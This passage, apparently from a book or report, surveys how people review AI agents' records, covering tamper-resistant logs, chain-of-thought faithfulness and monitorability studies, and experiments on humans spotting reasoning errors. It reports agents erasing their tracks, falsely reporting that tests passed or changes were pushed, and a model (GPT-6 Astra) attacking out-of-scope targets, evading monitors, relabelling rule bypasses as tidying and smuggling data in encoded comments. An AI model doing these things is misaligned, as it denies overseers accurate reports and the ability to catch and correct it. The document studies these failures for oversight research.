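Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. At each stage an organisation should work out who will have to account for what, and to whom, and then keep records that pass four tests:

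- Relevant to that particular relationship, since a regulator and an engineer need different things.
- Accurate, which includes being complete and representative.
- Proportionate to the level of detail the reviewer is likely to need.
- Comprehensible to that reviewer.

They call a process that meets these demands reviewable. This sense of the word is broader than whether a reader can find and understand an earlier entry, because it also covers whether anyone made the entry. In the invented example, the same report would require at least three different records.

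| Reviewer | Question | Useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Can I rely on 131? | The figure, with a note that it leaves out 24 undated rows |
| Engineer | Will the agent do this again? | The full log, with instructions, model version and settings |
| Outside auditor | Did anyone check the figure? | Who approved the report, when, and what they had seen |

Giving all three people the engineer's log would disclose everything, but the manager might never find the line about the undated rows. Cobbe and colleagues draw on Stohl and co-authors' idea of a "transparency paradox", in which too much visibility makes it harder for people to see what they need. An organisation can give reviewers too much material on purpose, or by accident because it never considered what they needed. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "unwitting opacity" for the opposite failure, when nobody thinks to record something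 that later turns out to matter. They also insist on records of what actually happened, because daily practice tends to drift from written procedure.

Cobbe and colleagues argue for what organisations should record, but they did not test whether reviewers with such records make better judgments. Their framework works best when an organisation can predict reviewers' questions, as a lender can when it makes thousands of similar decisions under familiar rules. Problems with AI agents are harder to predict, and nobody designing a record for reviewers would have chosen to include the file paths in AgentHarm's error messages. An organisation could instead record nearly everything and later select what a particular reader needs. Cobbe and colleagues accept that raw records may need to be adapted for readers in this way, but they are wary of recording everything.

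### The costs of keeping everything

Storage is no longer a very persuasive objection to keeping text logs. At roughly four characters per token, a log of a million tokens takes up about four megabytes. A company with a thousand such runs a day would produce about 1.5 terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Screenshots, network traffic and copies of the agent's working environment take up far more, so a company may have to choose which of those to keep.

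Privacy is a harder problem. When an agent opens the cancellations file, the tool output copies customers' details into the log, which may have weaker protection than the customer database. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records could reveal a lot about people if they leaked, and could attract law enforcement or surveillance agencies. They propose collecting only what is relevant and proportionate, encrypting it, restricting access and logging who looks at it. A company might also replace names with codes, or delete the personal details early and keep the sequence of steps for longer. But this can destroy evidence. For example, a log that contained only codes would not show that an agent had treated customers differently according to their surnames.

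Trade secrets lead to similar disputes. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian case in which an applicant could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party that claimed intellectual property protection. They recommend that customers agree contract terms before buying a system, so that they can audit the supplier or compel it to provide information. An outside evaluator can also inspect the material confidentially, and METR's work with the four developers shows that companies will sometimes agree to this. The public then has to trust the evaluator's account, because it can't see the material.

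### Keeping the record out of the system's reach

Even a complete archive is poor evidence if the agent could have changed it. Many agents can run commands on the computer where they work, so they can edit or delete a log stored there. An agent might do this only to clear disk space, or it might be hiding what it did. The Decoder notes that the 44 incidents in METR's May 2026 report, in which agents acted against their users' intentions, include active attempts to cover their tracks.

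As a precaution, operators usually have the scaffold, or another program outside the agent's control, send each entry immediately to a separate machine. That machine accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones, and the agent has no password or key for it. The operator can also give each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from its content and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone later alters an entry, the fingerprints from that entry onward will no longer match the log, unless that person can recalculate them all and replace every copy.

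The checks that developers introduced against distillation can also, unintentionally, expose edits to earlier text when a customer sends the conversation back. But they are a weak substitute for a protected log. On OpenAI's newest models, rewriting an earlier tool result triggers the check, but deleting the whole result may not, even though an investigator would want to know about the deletion.

Separate storage protects a log entry only after it has been written. An administrator who controls the storage machine may still be able to delete the log, so large organisations often give that control to people who don't run the agents. If an agent writes a script that prints "all tests passed" without running any tests, the log will contain the false output, and a reviewer can catch this only if the log also contains the script.

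## Whether the transcript shows what the model did

Secure storage can show that nobody altered a transcript, but not that the transcript is a true account of how the model reached its answer. Suppose the instructions in the cancellations example had mentioned that the board expected a figure below 140. The agent's stated reason for leaving out the undated rows, that it can't assign them to a month, would still be sensible. But if the agent would have counted those rows without that remark, the remark helped produce the answer and the transcript omits its influence. Reading more carefully wouldn't reveal this, because the text could be identical if the remark had made no difference.

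Many researchers nevertheless use transcripts as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as autonomous systems (17 of 27 papers).

### How a complete transcript can mislead

A language model writes one token at a time, doing a limited amount of computation on all the text so far to produce each one. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare this to solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing your memory every ten seconds. Each time, you can read the board and add one word. You might do several sums in your head and write down only the last result, or use abbreviations that an onlooker would misread. The board has to contain what you need to continue, which may be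 much less than an onlooker needs to follow your work.

They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. A program that calculates 42 needs the numbers before it, but a list of those numbers doesn't explain the calculation. Another program could work out two numbers at a time and write down only the second. A third could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads one back. Its notes would run 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and it would still give the right answer.

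This shows that models could use words this strangely, but they may not. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that training on huge amounts of human writing may push models towards using words in their ordinary sense. They also cite experiments in which researchers trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still got accurate answers, so at least some models can produce text that contributes little or nothing to the answer.

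Researchers test whether a transcript omits a cause of the model's answer by planting one. They ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If the hint makes the model switch to A more often than to the other options, it has influenced the answer, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a LessWrong post, describes a paper in which models often used the hint without mentioning it. Turpin and colleagues had found something similar in 2023 with sets of questions that differed in one biasing feature. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a post otherwise sceptical of such findings, the feature changed the answers but appeared in none of the transcripts.

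Models differ a good deal in how well their transcripts show what they did. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* gives QwQ 32B, which was trained to reason at length, a score of 81.7% on the Stanford hint, against 43.9% for Qwen 2.5 72B, which was not. It also finds that many models fail to mention a misleading hint even when they keep their correct answer, which it counts as hidden unfaithfulness. This seems too strict, because leaving out a hint that had no effect conceals no cause of the answer, although an auditor might still like to know that the model had noticed it.

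Hints may also be becoming less useful as a test. Anthropic has reported that Claude Opus 4 uses them much less than earlier models did, and if a hint doesn't affect the answer, a transcript that doesn't mention it has left nothing out. Developers could see this as an improvement in the models, but it gives them fewer chances to check whether the transcripts are complete.

### Predicting which sentence mattered

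Even if a transcript contains every important step, readers may be wrong about how the steps are connected. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a transcript influenced later ones.

To establish the right answers, the researchers deleted one sentence, kept the others, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new version differed in meaning, the later sentence had depended on the deleted one. Let q be the question, s₁, s₂ and so on the sentences of the reasoning, and M the next sentence that the model writes:

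> sₖ → sₜ if and only if M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without sₖ), for k < t − 1

The arrow means that the target sentence sₜ causally depends on sₖ, and ≉ means that the two versions differ in meaning. The condition at the end leaves out the sentence just before the target, because a model that loses its latest sentence will write it again. The researchers made the model always choose the most probable token so that random variation could not change the result. A second language model rated the similarity of the two versions on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted a score of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and they discarded everything in between.

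One of their questions is how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target is the model's seventh sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The reader has to pick the one marked sentence whose removal would change the target.

| Sentence | Option | Effect of removing it on the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An opening remark about James's sprints | A | No change |
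| 2. A restatement of the facts, including the 60 metres | B | No change |
| 3. The goal: metres per week | Not an option | |
| 4. "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." | C | Change |
| 5. "First, let's understand the components here." | D | No change |
| 6. Three sprints a session, three sessions a week | Not an option | |

The answer is C. When the researchers removed it, the model began a sentence with "So first, maybe I should find" instead of writing the target. B contains the 60 metres, but the question also gives that distance, so the model can write the target without B.

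The researchers built 50 such questions from the reasoning of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on 15 school-level maths problems. They gave the questions to 80 people with English as a first language and at least a bachelor's degree, and paid bonuses for high scores. Each question showed how the target would begin without the crucial sentence, which should have made the question easier.

Across 4,000 responses, participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48%. People with a scientific or technical background did no better than others, and neither did people who used AI often. Taking longer over a question didn't help. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was correct only 40% of the time. A company that asked several reviewers to explain a transcript and took their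 agreement as confirmation could therefore become confident in a wrong explanation.

The overall average combines participants' score of 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, well above chance, with their score of 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing. On Qwen-3's transcripts, the sentences that looked important to people tended to be the wrong ones. But there were only about 25 questions for each model, so the difference might be partly due to which sentences the researchers selected.

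### What the low score means for oversight

Levy and colleagues conclude that people should investigate reasoning text rather than take it at face value. The experiment supports that advice, but the 29% is a poor measure of how well overseers can use a transcript.

Part of the difficulty is that deleting a sentence shows whether the model needed it, given the rest of the text, which is different from whether the model used it. If a manager reads the same figure in two emails, deleting either one would leave the manager's decision unchanged, but that doesn't mean neither email influenced it. The reasoning in the experiment often repeats information in this way. In one problem, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20. The target sentence multiplies 20 by 4, and the most popular choice was the sentence giving the ratio. This was wrong by the researchers' definition,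 probably because the model had repeated the ratio just before the target. But repetition can't explain everything, because the correct choice was the statement that Seattle has 20 sheep, and that fact also appeared elsewhere.

Some of the dependencies concern how the model phrases its work more than how it solves the problem. In another question, the model calculates the price of 16 glasses as $64 and then writes, "Wait, is that right?" When its first sentence, "Okay, let's see," was removed, the model went straight on to state the total. The effect is real and rather unsettling, because a throwaway remark decided whether the model paused to check its work. But it may also show how sensitive the method is. If two continuations are almost equally probable, removing nearly anything could change which is more probable, and a model that always takes the most probable token will then write something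 different. The experiment tracked changes in the next sentence and didn't test whether the final answer also changed.

The problems were also easy, and both models solved all of them. Levy and colleagues chose easy problems so that participants could concentrate on the connections between sentences. But a model that hardly needs to write anything down to solve a problem can fill its transcript with text that has little effect on its answer. On harder problems the written steps may matter more, and their connections may be easier to see, but this experiment can't show whether this is so.

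Most important for oversight, participants had to predict what a model would write if someone changed its text, which is usually not what an overseer needs to know. The manager in the cancellations example needs to notice the sentence stating that the agent is leaving out 24 rows, and can do so without knowing which earlier sentence prompted it. Researchers have tested people separately on a third task, finding planted errors. The low score matters most when a reviewer wants to explain an agent's behaviour, for example by claiming that it left out the rows because it couldn't date them. The reviewer can test that claim by rerunning the agent with the dates filled in or the remark about the board removed, but reading the original transcript more closely probably won't settle it.

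### Plans, actions and closing reports

A reader can check an agent's plan and final report against its log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared plans, logs and reports in a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, but only 670 sessions include any reasoning, mostly in fragments so short that they look like summaries.

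The researchers sorted planned steps, tool calls and claims in the reports into six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then measured how far the agent had departed from its plan:

> Divergence = 1 − (longest sequence shared by plan and log ÷ number of planned steps)

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but only reads and edits it. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log in the planned order, so divergence is one third. If the agent then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests, both claims match the plan, but only the first matches the log. The researchers subtract the share of claims that match the log (0.5) from the share that match the plan (1), which gives a score of 0.5. A positive score means that the report matches the plan more closely than it matches the log.

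Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. This figure is approximate because a language model extracted the steps from the agents' prose. Researchers checked 171 of the extracted steps by hand and found 33 that the agents hadn't stated. Abandoning a plan is often sensible, since an agent learns about the code as it works. Developers were no more likely to correct the code afterwards when the agent had strayed further from its plan.

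The closing reports mentioned only 9.4% of the actions in the log, but the counting method makes this look worse than it is. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a claim to have updated twelve files would count as one edit. A second measure, with a similar problem, tested how well a language model could list the agent's actions from the report alone. Its list typically scored 0.14, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction, but a list of four correct actions out of 59 would score only about 0.13. Both measures show that the reports are short, but not whether they leave out what a developer most needs to know.

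Reports resembled the plan more than the log in 38.7% of the sessions where the comparison was possible, and did so more often as the plan and log diverged. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich read this as a drift back towards the plan when the agent has abandoned it. But some of this pattern follows from the arithmetic. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, every part of the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the report can't resemble the plan more. That becomes possible only when the plan and log differ. The drift may still be real, but the correlation overstates the evidence for it.

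The study has no reliable figure for how often the reports are false, which is what an overseer would most like to know. A language model judged whether the log supported each claim, and the researchers checked 99 of the harder cases by hand. Of those 99, the model judged 67% supported and the human reader only 36%. Because the two agreed poorly, the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts across the full collection. The hand-checked cases are still useful as examples. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another said it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no such command. The missing command would be fairly easy to notice in the log, but a reader who trusts these reports has no reason to open it.

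### What an incomplete transcript can still reveal

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that developers don't need a transcript to contain everything that influenced a decision, as long as it contains enough for them to monitor the model. METR suggests thinking of the transcript as a scratchpad that helps a model with tasks that need memory or planning. If a model can't do a task without its scratchpad, it has to write something useful there, and a monitor can look for it.

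METR tested this with clues that let models answer questions they couldn't otherwise have answered. Some clues were simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down, while others had to be worked out. METR reports in its *June–August 2025 Progress Report* that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the transcript almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to tell that the model was using it. This helps to explain why transcripts do so badly in the hint tests. Following a professor's suggestion takes almost no reasoning, so the model can easily do it without leaving a trace in the transcript. A contributor to a LessWrong discussion of *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 paper on such omissions, made the same point and argued that a model would need many more steps to work out how to deceive its developers.

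The argument is persuasive for long, difficult schemes. It is less reassuring about the remark in the cancellations example, because a model can shade a judgment towards what the board wants without an elaborate plan. Many of the faults that overseers worry about in everyday work also require no such plan.

In 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, a group of 41 researchers from several AI companies and research groups, several of them from OpenAI, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, the paper's position is that chain of thought is a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. It is fragile because nobody designed these transcripts as evidence, so a change in how developers train or build models could make them less informative.

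Developers therefore need to measure what they might lose. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use a language model to rate transcripts on legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored highly on both in October 2025. But the agent's explanation for leaving out the undated rows would also score well on both, even if the remark about the board had influenced the agent. High coverage shows that the written reasons are sufficient for the answer, but not that they were the model's reasons.

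OpenAI uses a more demanding set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. A second language model, the monitor, reads a record and answers a question about what the first model did, and the researchers compare its answer with the known one. In some tests, the researchers plant a hint, as above. In others, the monitor has to say which steps the model took on a maths problem with few possible solutions, or whether a model that wrote some code was trying to cheat.

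The score, g-mean², is the monitor's hit rate multiplied by one minus its false-alarm rate (*Monitorability as a Free Gift*, 2026). A monitor that flags everything scores zero. The invented Reader B from the discussion of signal detection would score 0.77 × 0.93 = 0.72. Unlike d′, the score changes with the reader's criterion. Reader A would score 0.47 when cautious about flagging and 0.59 when less cautious. Two models can therefore get different scores because the monitor flags one writing style more readily than another.

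Hint tests also need to exclude questions on which the hint has no effect, since a monitor can't detect an influence that doesn't exist. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling 30 answers with the hint and 30 without, and keeping the questions on which the hint makes a difference. Its researchers then calculate the score from separate answers, because those used to choose the questions would tend to exaggerate the effect.

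In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), monitors that could read the reasoning did much better on these tests than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. They also generally did better as the reasoning got longer.

In a separate evaluation in the same card, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave GPT-6 Astra simulated computer-security challenges and found that it sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope. In a group of runs chosen because they were likely to provoke this, the model considered the scope in its reasoning every time. The reasoning shows that the model had not overlooked the limits, at least in those runs, even if it omits other influences on the model. A reviewer who saw only the attacks might have concluded otherwise.

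### The decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, reports that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what the reasoning contained. When OpenAI told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, apparently mainly on tasks that need little written reasoning.

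OpenAI added that its findings came largely from tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, and that the model was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. It is easy to read too much into the first point. The system card also reports tests in which nobody encouraged Astra to hide anything, and monitors that read only its reasoning did worse in those tests too, at most reasoning lengths.

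Astra's transcripts were often too short to contain the evidence the monitor needed, and some were empty. On several tests, the difference between the two models largely disappeared when OpenAI compared transcripts of similar length.

On other tests the gap remained in long transcripts. In one set of health questions, OpenAI's intervention shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave a seemingly independent justification. This resembles the example of the board's remark, although Astra was more open in its final answers than GPT-5.6 Sol about having used the added material. An overseer who reads only the reasoning could miss an influence that is disclosed in the answer. In a set of coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a way of getting round a rule as ordinary tidying of the code, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had more openly called it a bypass. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment,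 but such a description can mislead a reader whether or not it was deliberate.

Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but this is not always reassuring. In one test, both models smuggled out confidential figures. The monitor caught Astra more often because Astra mostly hid the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods. Some other differences came from the monitor's mistakes, and one rested on only two missed cases.

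AISI measured the difficulty of maths problems in minutes and estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve 30.9-minute problems half the time, compared with 3.6-minute problems for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If the estimate is even roughly right, Astra can do many more tasks without writing its reasoning down, and those tasks fall outside the category for which METR found transcripts so reliable. Astra also followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though its control weakened over longer stretches.

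AISI reported that people could still generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but that it was more compressed than its predecessor's and contained more phrases with no clear meaning. Some of those phrases would probably make sense to a reader who knew the context. On long simulated security tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries AISI expected never arrived. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

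OpenAI is still investigating why Astra has more control over its reasoning. It is fairly confident that training did not directly reward or penalise what the reasoning said, and it doesn't think architectural changes are responsible. Press reports had said that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more work before writing anything. Several safety experts told Fortune, for *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), that they were worried mainly about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

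OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It did not say what the limit is. It is also looking at alternatives to reading the reasoning, including monitoring the model's internal activity and training models to confess to misbehaviour. A confession would still be text written by the model, so an overseer would need a way to check it against what the model did.

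## How people find errors in a written chain of reasoning

Readers can check whether the reasoning in a transcript is sound even if they can't tell whether it reflects what produced the answer. Their ability to find errors is easier to study than faithfulness, because researchers can plant an error at a known step and see who finds it.

### What a reader does

A bathroom floor is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, and the tiles measure 6 inches. What is its area in square feet? Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, use this problem to illustrate an experiment on finding errors. An invented faulty solution might run:

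> 1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches.
> 2. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches.
> 3. That makes 5 feet by 12 feet.
> 4. The area is 5 × 12 = 60 square feet.

A reader can begin by working out what answer to expect. Someone who works out that the floor is 5 feet by 10 expects an area of 50 square feet, and knows that 60 is wrong before reading any of the steps. To find the error, the reader has to follow the solution, keep track of what each line takes from earlier lines, and test a line that looks doubtful. Checking line 4 alone doesn't reveal the error, because 5 × 12 is 60. The error is in line 3, which converts 120 inches to 12 feet instead of 10. The reader can then decide what to do, perhaps correcting the conversion and keeping the rest.

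People who can solve a problem themselves may therefore notice an error without using the reasoning, but they still need the reasoning to locate the error. The manager in the cancellations example has no expected figure to compare with 131, and so needs the record even to notice the error.

Real chains of reasoning are often much longer than four lines. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models before designing a tool for diagnosing errors. Each read a chain that contained errors and tried to understand it, find the wrong steps and work out what had caused them. They started in different places. One first considered whether the model's plan was reasonable, another went to the key assumptions and results, and a third looked for errors where the model repeated itself.

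Many of the nine participants found the chain too long and repetitive. When a model revises an earlier step or tries another approach, the reader also has to work out which version the final answer rests on, and four participants said they couldn't trace premises to conclusions. Some tested steps by searching the web or relying on what they already knew. The survey describes what participants found difficult, but doesn't measure how many errors they missed.

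Sometimes a reader can find an error only by checking outside sources. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a model has to work out how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The model states that the launch was in 1992 and subtracts. The subtraction follows from the premise, but the launch was in 1990, and a reader who doesn't know that can't find the error by rereading the chain.

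### Missing steps are harder to notice than wrong ones

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested which kinds of error people notice. They showed each of 800 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk (an online marketplace for small paid tasks), one picture with a short scenario, a model's verdict on whether the conduct was morally acceptable, and the reasoning for that verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important premise or step (an omission), made the reasoning contradict itself, or added an invented detail (a hallucination). They asked each person whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's percentages.

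| Chain | Readers who reported an error | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.7 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 1.4 |

Readers can point to a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but to notice an omission they need some idea of what should have been there. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention, rather than overlooked it. Omissions still matter in practice, because they were the most common fault when the researchers had a language model classify errors in unedited chains from six models. In the cancellations example, a report that gives the figure of 131 without mentioning the undated rows contains an omission.

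Readers who missed an error agreed with the verdict almost as much as readers of sound chains did, averaging 4.08 and 4.21 respectively on a seven-point scale. Readers who noticed the error averaged 3.30. Readers may check less carefully when they like the conclusion, or they may accept the conclusion because they found nothing wrong. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and Park and colleagues don't claim that agreement causes inattention.

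The researchers also varied the wording of the chains, using words such as "might" in some and "definitely" in others. Readers reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged chains and 40.5% of the confident ones, but their trust in the system hardly changed. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes readers less critical. However, these averages include chains with no errors (the average for faulty chains alone would be about 58%), so a confident tone may have made readers less willing to report any error, including errors that weren't there. The drop was largest for omissions, which suggests that at least some of it came from readers missing real errors.

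Tone can also change within a chain. One person who tried Chen and colleagues' tool read a model's attempt to recall some baseball statistics. The model first qualified a figure with "but I'm not sure", then treated it as fact in later steps without checking anything. Someone reading only the later steps would see no sign of doubt.

### Six ways of writing out a solution

Developers can prompt a model to organise its reasoning in different ways, and it seems natural to expect that a clear structure would make errors easier to find. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats:

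- Standard I/O: the model answers directly, with no prompt to reason.
- Zero-shot chain of thought: plain reasoning that follows the instruction "Let's think step by step".
- Self-consistency: the model writes several separate chains and takes the answer that most of them reach.
- Plan-and-Solve: the model writes a plan and then carries it out.
- Least-to-Most: the model divides the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order.
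- Buffer of Thoughts: the model takes a general template for that type of problem and applies it.

OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote all the solutions. The researchers selected 27 problems, nine each from GSM8K (school arithmetic), HotPotQA (questions that require combining facts from several passages) and BBH (logic and symbol puzzles). They kept only problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in all six formats, so that differences in the answers wouldn't affect the comparison. They planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in each of 42 solutions.

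Fifty people recruited in university classes each worked on three problems from one collection and saw every problem in all six formats, in random order. One problem tested whether they could follow the structure, another whether they could find errors, and the third how much they would rely on the reasoning. At the end they chose the format they had found most helpful overall.

| Format | Preferred overall | Sound solutions flagged (false alarms) | Faulty solutions flagged (hits) | Correct step named (localisation) |
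|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-Solve | 26% | 19.2% (5 of 26) | 95.8% (23 of 24) | 57.1% (12 of 21) |
| Plain step by step | 22% | 7.7% (2 of 26) | 91.7% (22 of 24) | 95.5% (21 of 22) |
| Least-to-Most | 22% | 20.8% (5 of 24) | 92.3% (24 of 26) | 90.5% (19 of 21) |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 14% | 17.4% (4 of 23) | 96.3% (26 of 27) | 52.2% (12 of 23) |
| Standard I/O | 6% | 12.5% (3 of 24) | 96.2% (25 of 26) | 60.0% (15 of 25) |
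| Self-consistency | 0% | 12.5% (13 of 104) | 93.5% (43 of 46) | 73.2% (30 of 41) |

The remaining 10% had no preference. The last column leaves out readers who suspected an error but couldn't say where it was.

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but check plain reasoning better. The table only partly supports this. Overall, 13 people preferred Plan-and-Solve and 11 preferred plain reasoning. On more specific questions, participants most often chose plain reasoning for understanding the steps, tracing the answer and detecting errors. They most often chose Least-to-Most as the format that made errors easiest to locate, and they did locate errors well with it.

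The difference in false alarms is also weak evidence. Readers raised two false alarms with plain reasoning and five with Plan-and-Solve. If the formats made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 42% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. Readers were also about as good at telling faulty solutions from sound ones in both formats, with a d′ of about 2.8 for plain reasoning and 2.6 for Plan-and-Solve.

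The gap in localisation is much harder to attribute to chance. By the same test, a difference as large as 21 of 22 against 12 of 21 would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. People named the correct step in 21 of 24 faulty solutions with plain reasoning and 12 of 24 with Plan-and-Solve, counting those where the reader missed the error or couldn't place it. One possible reason is that a plan and its execution cover the same reasoning, so readers have two places they could name as the error. But each format came from a different prompt, so the solutions also differed in length, wording and detail, which Lim and colleagues acknowledge could have contributed.

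The HotPotQA problems complicate some of the other comparisons. The researchers planted errors in them only in the Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts versions, because they could edit facts cleanly in those two formats. The faulty solutions in the other four formats came only from arithmetic and logic problems. When plain reasoning does better than Buffer of Thoughts in the combined figures, the reason could therefore be the format or the type of problem. The comparison between plain reasoning and Plan-and-Solve avoids this difficulty, since neither had errors planted in HotPotQA problems.

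The hit rates suggest that errors were too easy to notice for format to matter. Readers flagged more than 90% of faulty solutions in every format, including Standard I/O, which is meant to show no reasoning. They had also already seen up to five other versions of the same problem, so they could notice when one disagreed with the rest, whereas an overseer rarely has five other solutions to compare. The solutions averaged only 3.8 steps, and readers didn't have to search for a doubtful passage.

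Even when readers found the step containing the error, they often misidentified what was wrong with it. They chose the right type of error in 43 of 109 such cases overall, and in none of the 12 with Plan-and-Solve. They also disagreed about which steps mattered most, with agreement ranging from 0.11 to 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lowest for Buffer of Thoughts, although readers were best at noticing a change of approach in that format. Headings and templates can show readers how a solution is organised but still leave them unsure which line the answer depends on.

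### Displaying the same steps differently

Lim and colleagues changed what the model wrote, while Zhou and colleagues kept the underlying steps the same and changed how the screen presented them. They randomly assigned undergraduates to one of four interfaces and analysed the results of 125, after excluding four whose average times were extremely short or long. Each student judged ten solutions to GSM8K problems, each with four to seven steps, and named the faulty step in any solution they thought was wrong.

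The first interface showed ordinary text. The second showed the text one step at a time, with important quantities highlighted. The third showed the steps as lines of simplified code, with a panel tracking each value. The fourth showed a graph with quantities as nodes, connected by the operations that led from one to the next.

| Interface | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step named correctly | Average seconds per solution |
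|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Participants did significantly better with each of the three interactive interfaces than with plain text, both at judging solutions and at naming the faulty step. The three interfaces did not differ significantly from one another on judging solutions, so the graph's apparent advantage may be due to chance. Times did not differ significantly between any two interfaces, including plain text. The seven-second gap between the graph and plain text is small compared with the standard deviation of about 40 seconds.

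Nine of every ten solutions were faulty, so a student who marked everything as wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group averaged. The first column is therefore hard to interpret, because the interactive interfaces may have made students better at detecting errors or just more suspicious. Localisation is better evidence, because a student can't find the wrong step through suspicion alone. Someone guessing among four to seven steps would be right between 14% and 25% of the time. The graph raised the localisation score by 19 percentage points over plain text.

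Another reason for caution is that Zhou and colleagues report the same test result, H(3) = 13.12, for judgments, localisation and time. Three different measures would almost never produce the same figure, so at least two of these results are probably misprints. The figures for comparisons between pairs of interfaces do differ. When the researchers analysed each of the nine error types separately, they found no significant differences between interfaces, though each student had seen only one example of each type.

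All three interactive interfaces kept the problem and a summary of its quantities beside the solution, gave each quantity its own colour and had controls for moving through the steps, so it isn't clear which feature helped. Researchers would have to add the features to plain text one at a time to find out. The summary may have helped by giving students something to check each step against, much as the target picture did for the helper in the jigsaw experiment. A student can find an error without solving the problem by noticing that a number in a step differs from the one in the summary.

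### A tool that flags suspicious steps

Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag to suggest where people should look for errors in chains of reasoning that often have a hundred steps, too many to fit on a screen. The tool splits the chain into sentences, and a language model labels each one by its function, such as planning, calculating or checking earlier work. The model also sets aside sentences that make no checkable claim, such as "Let us consider this approach", and links each remaining claim to the earlier claims it relies on.

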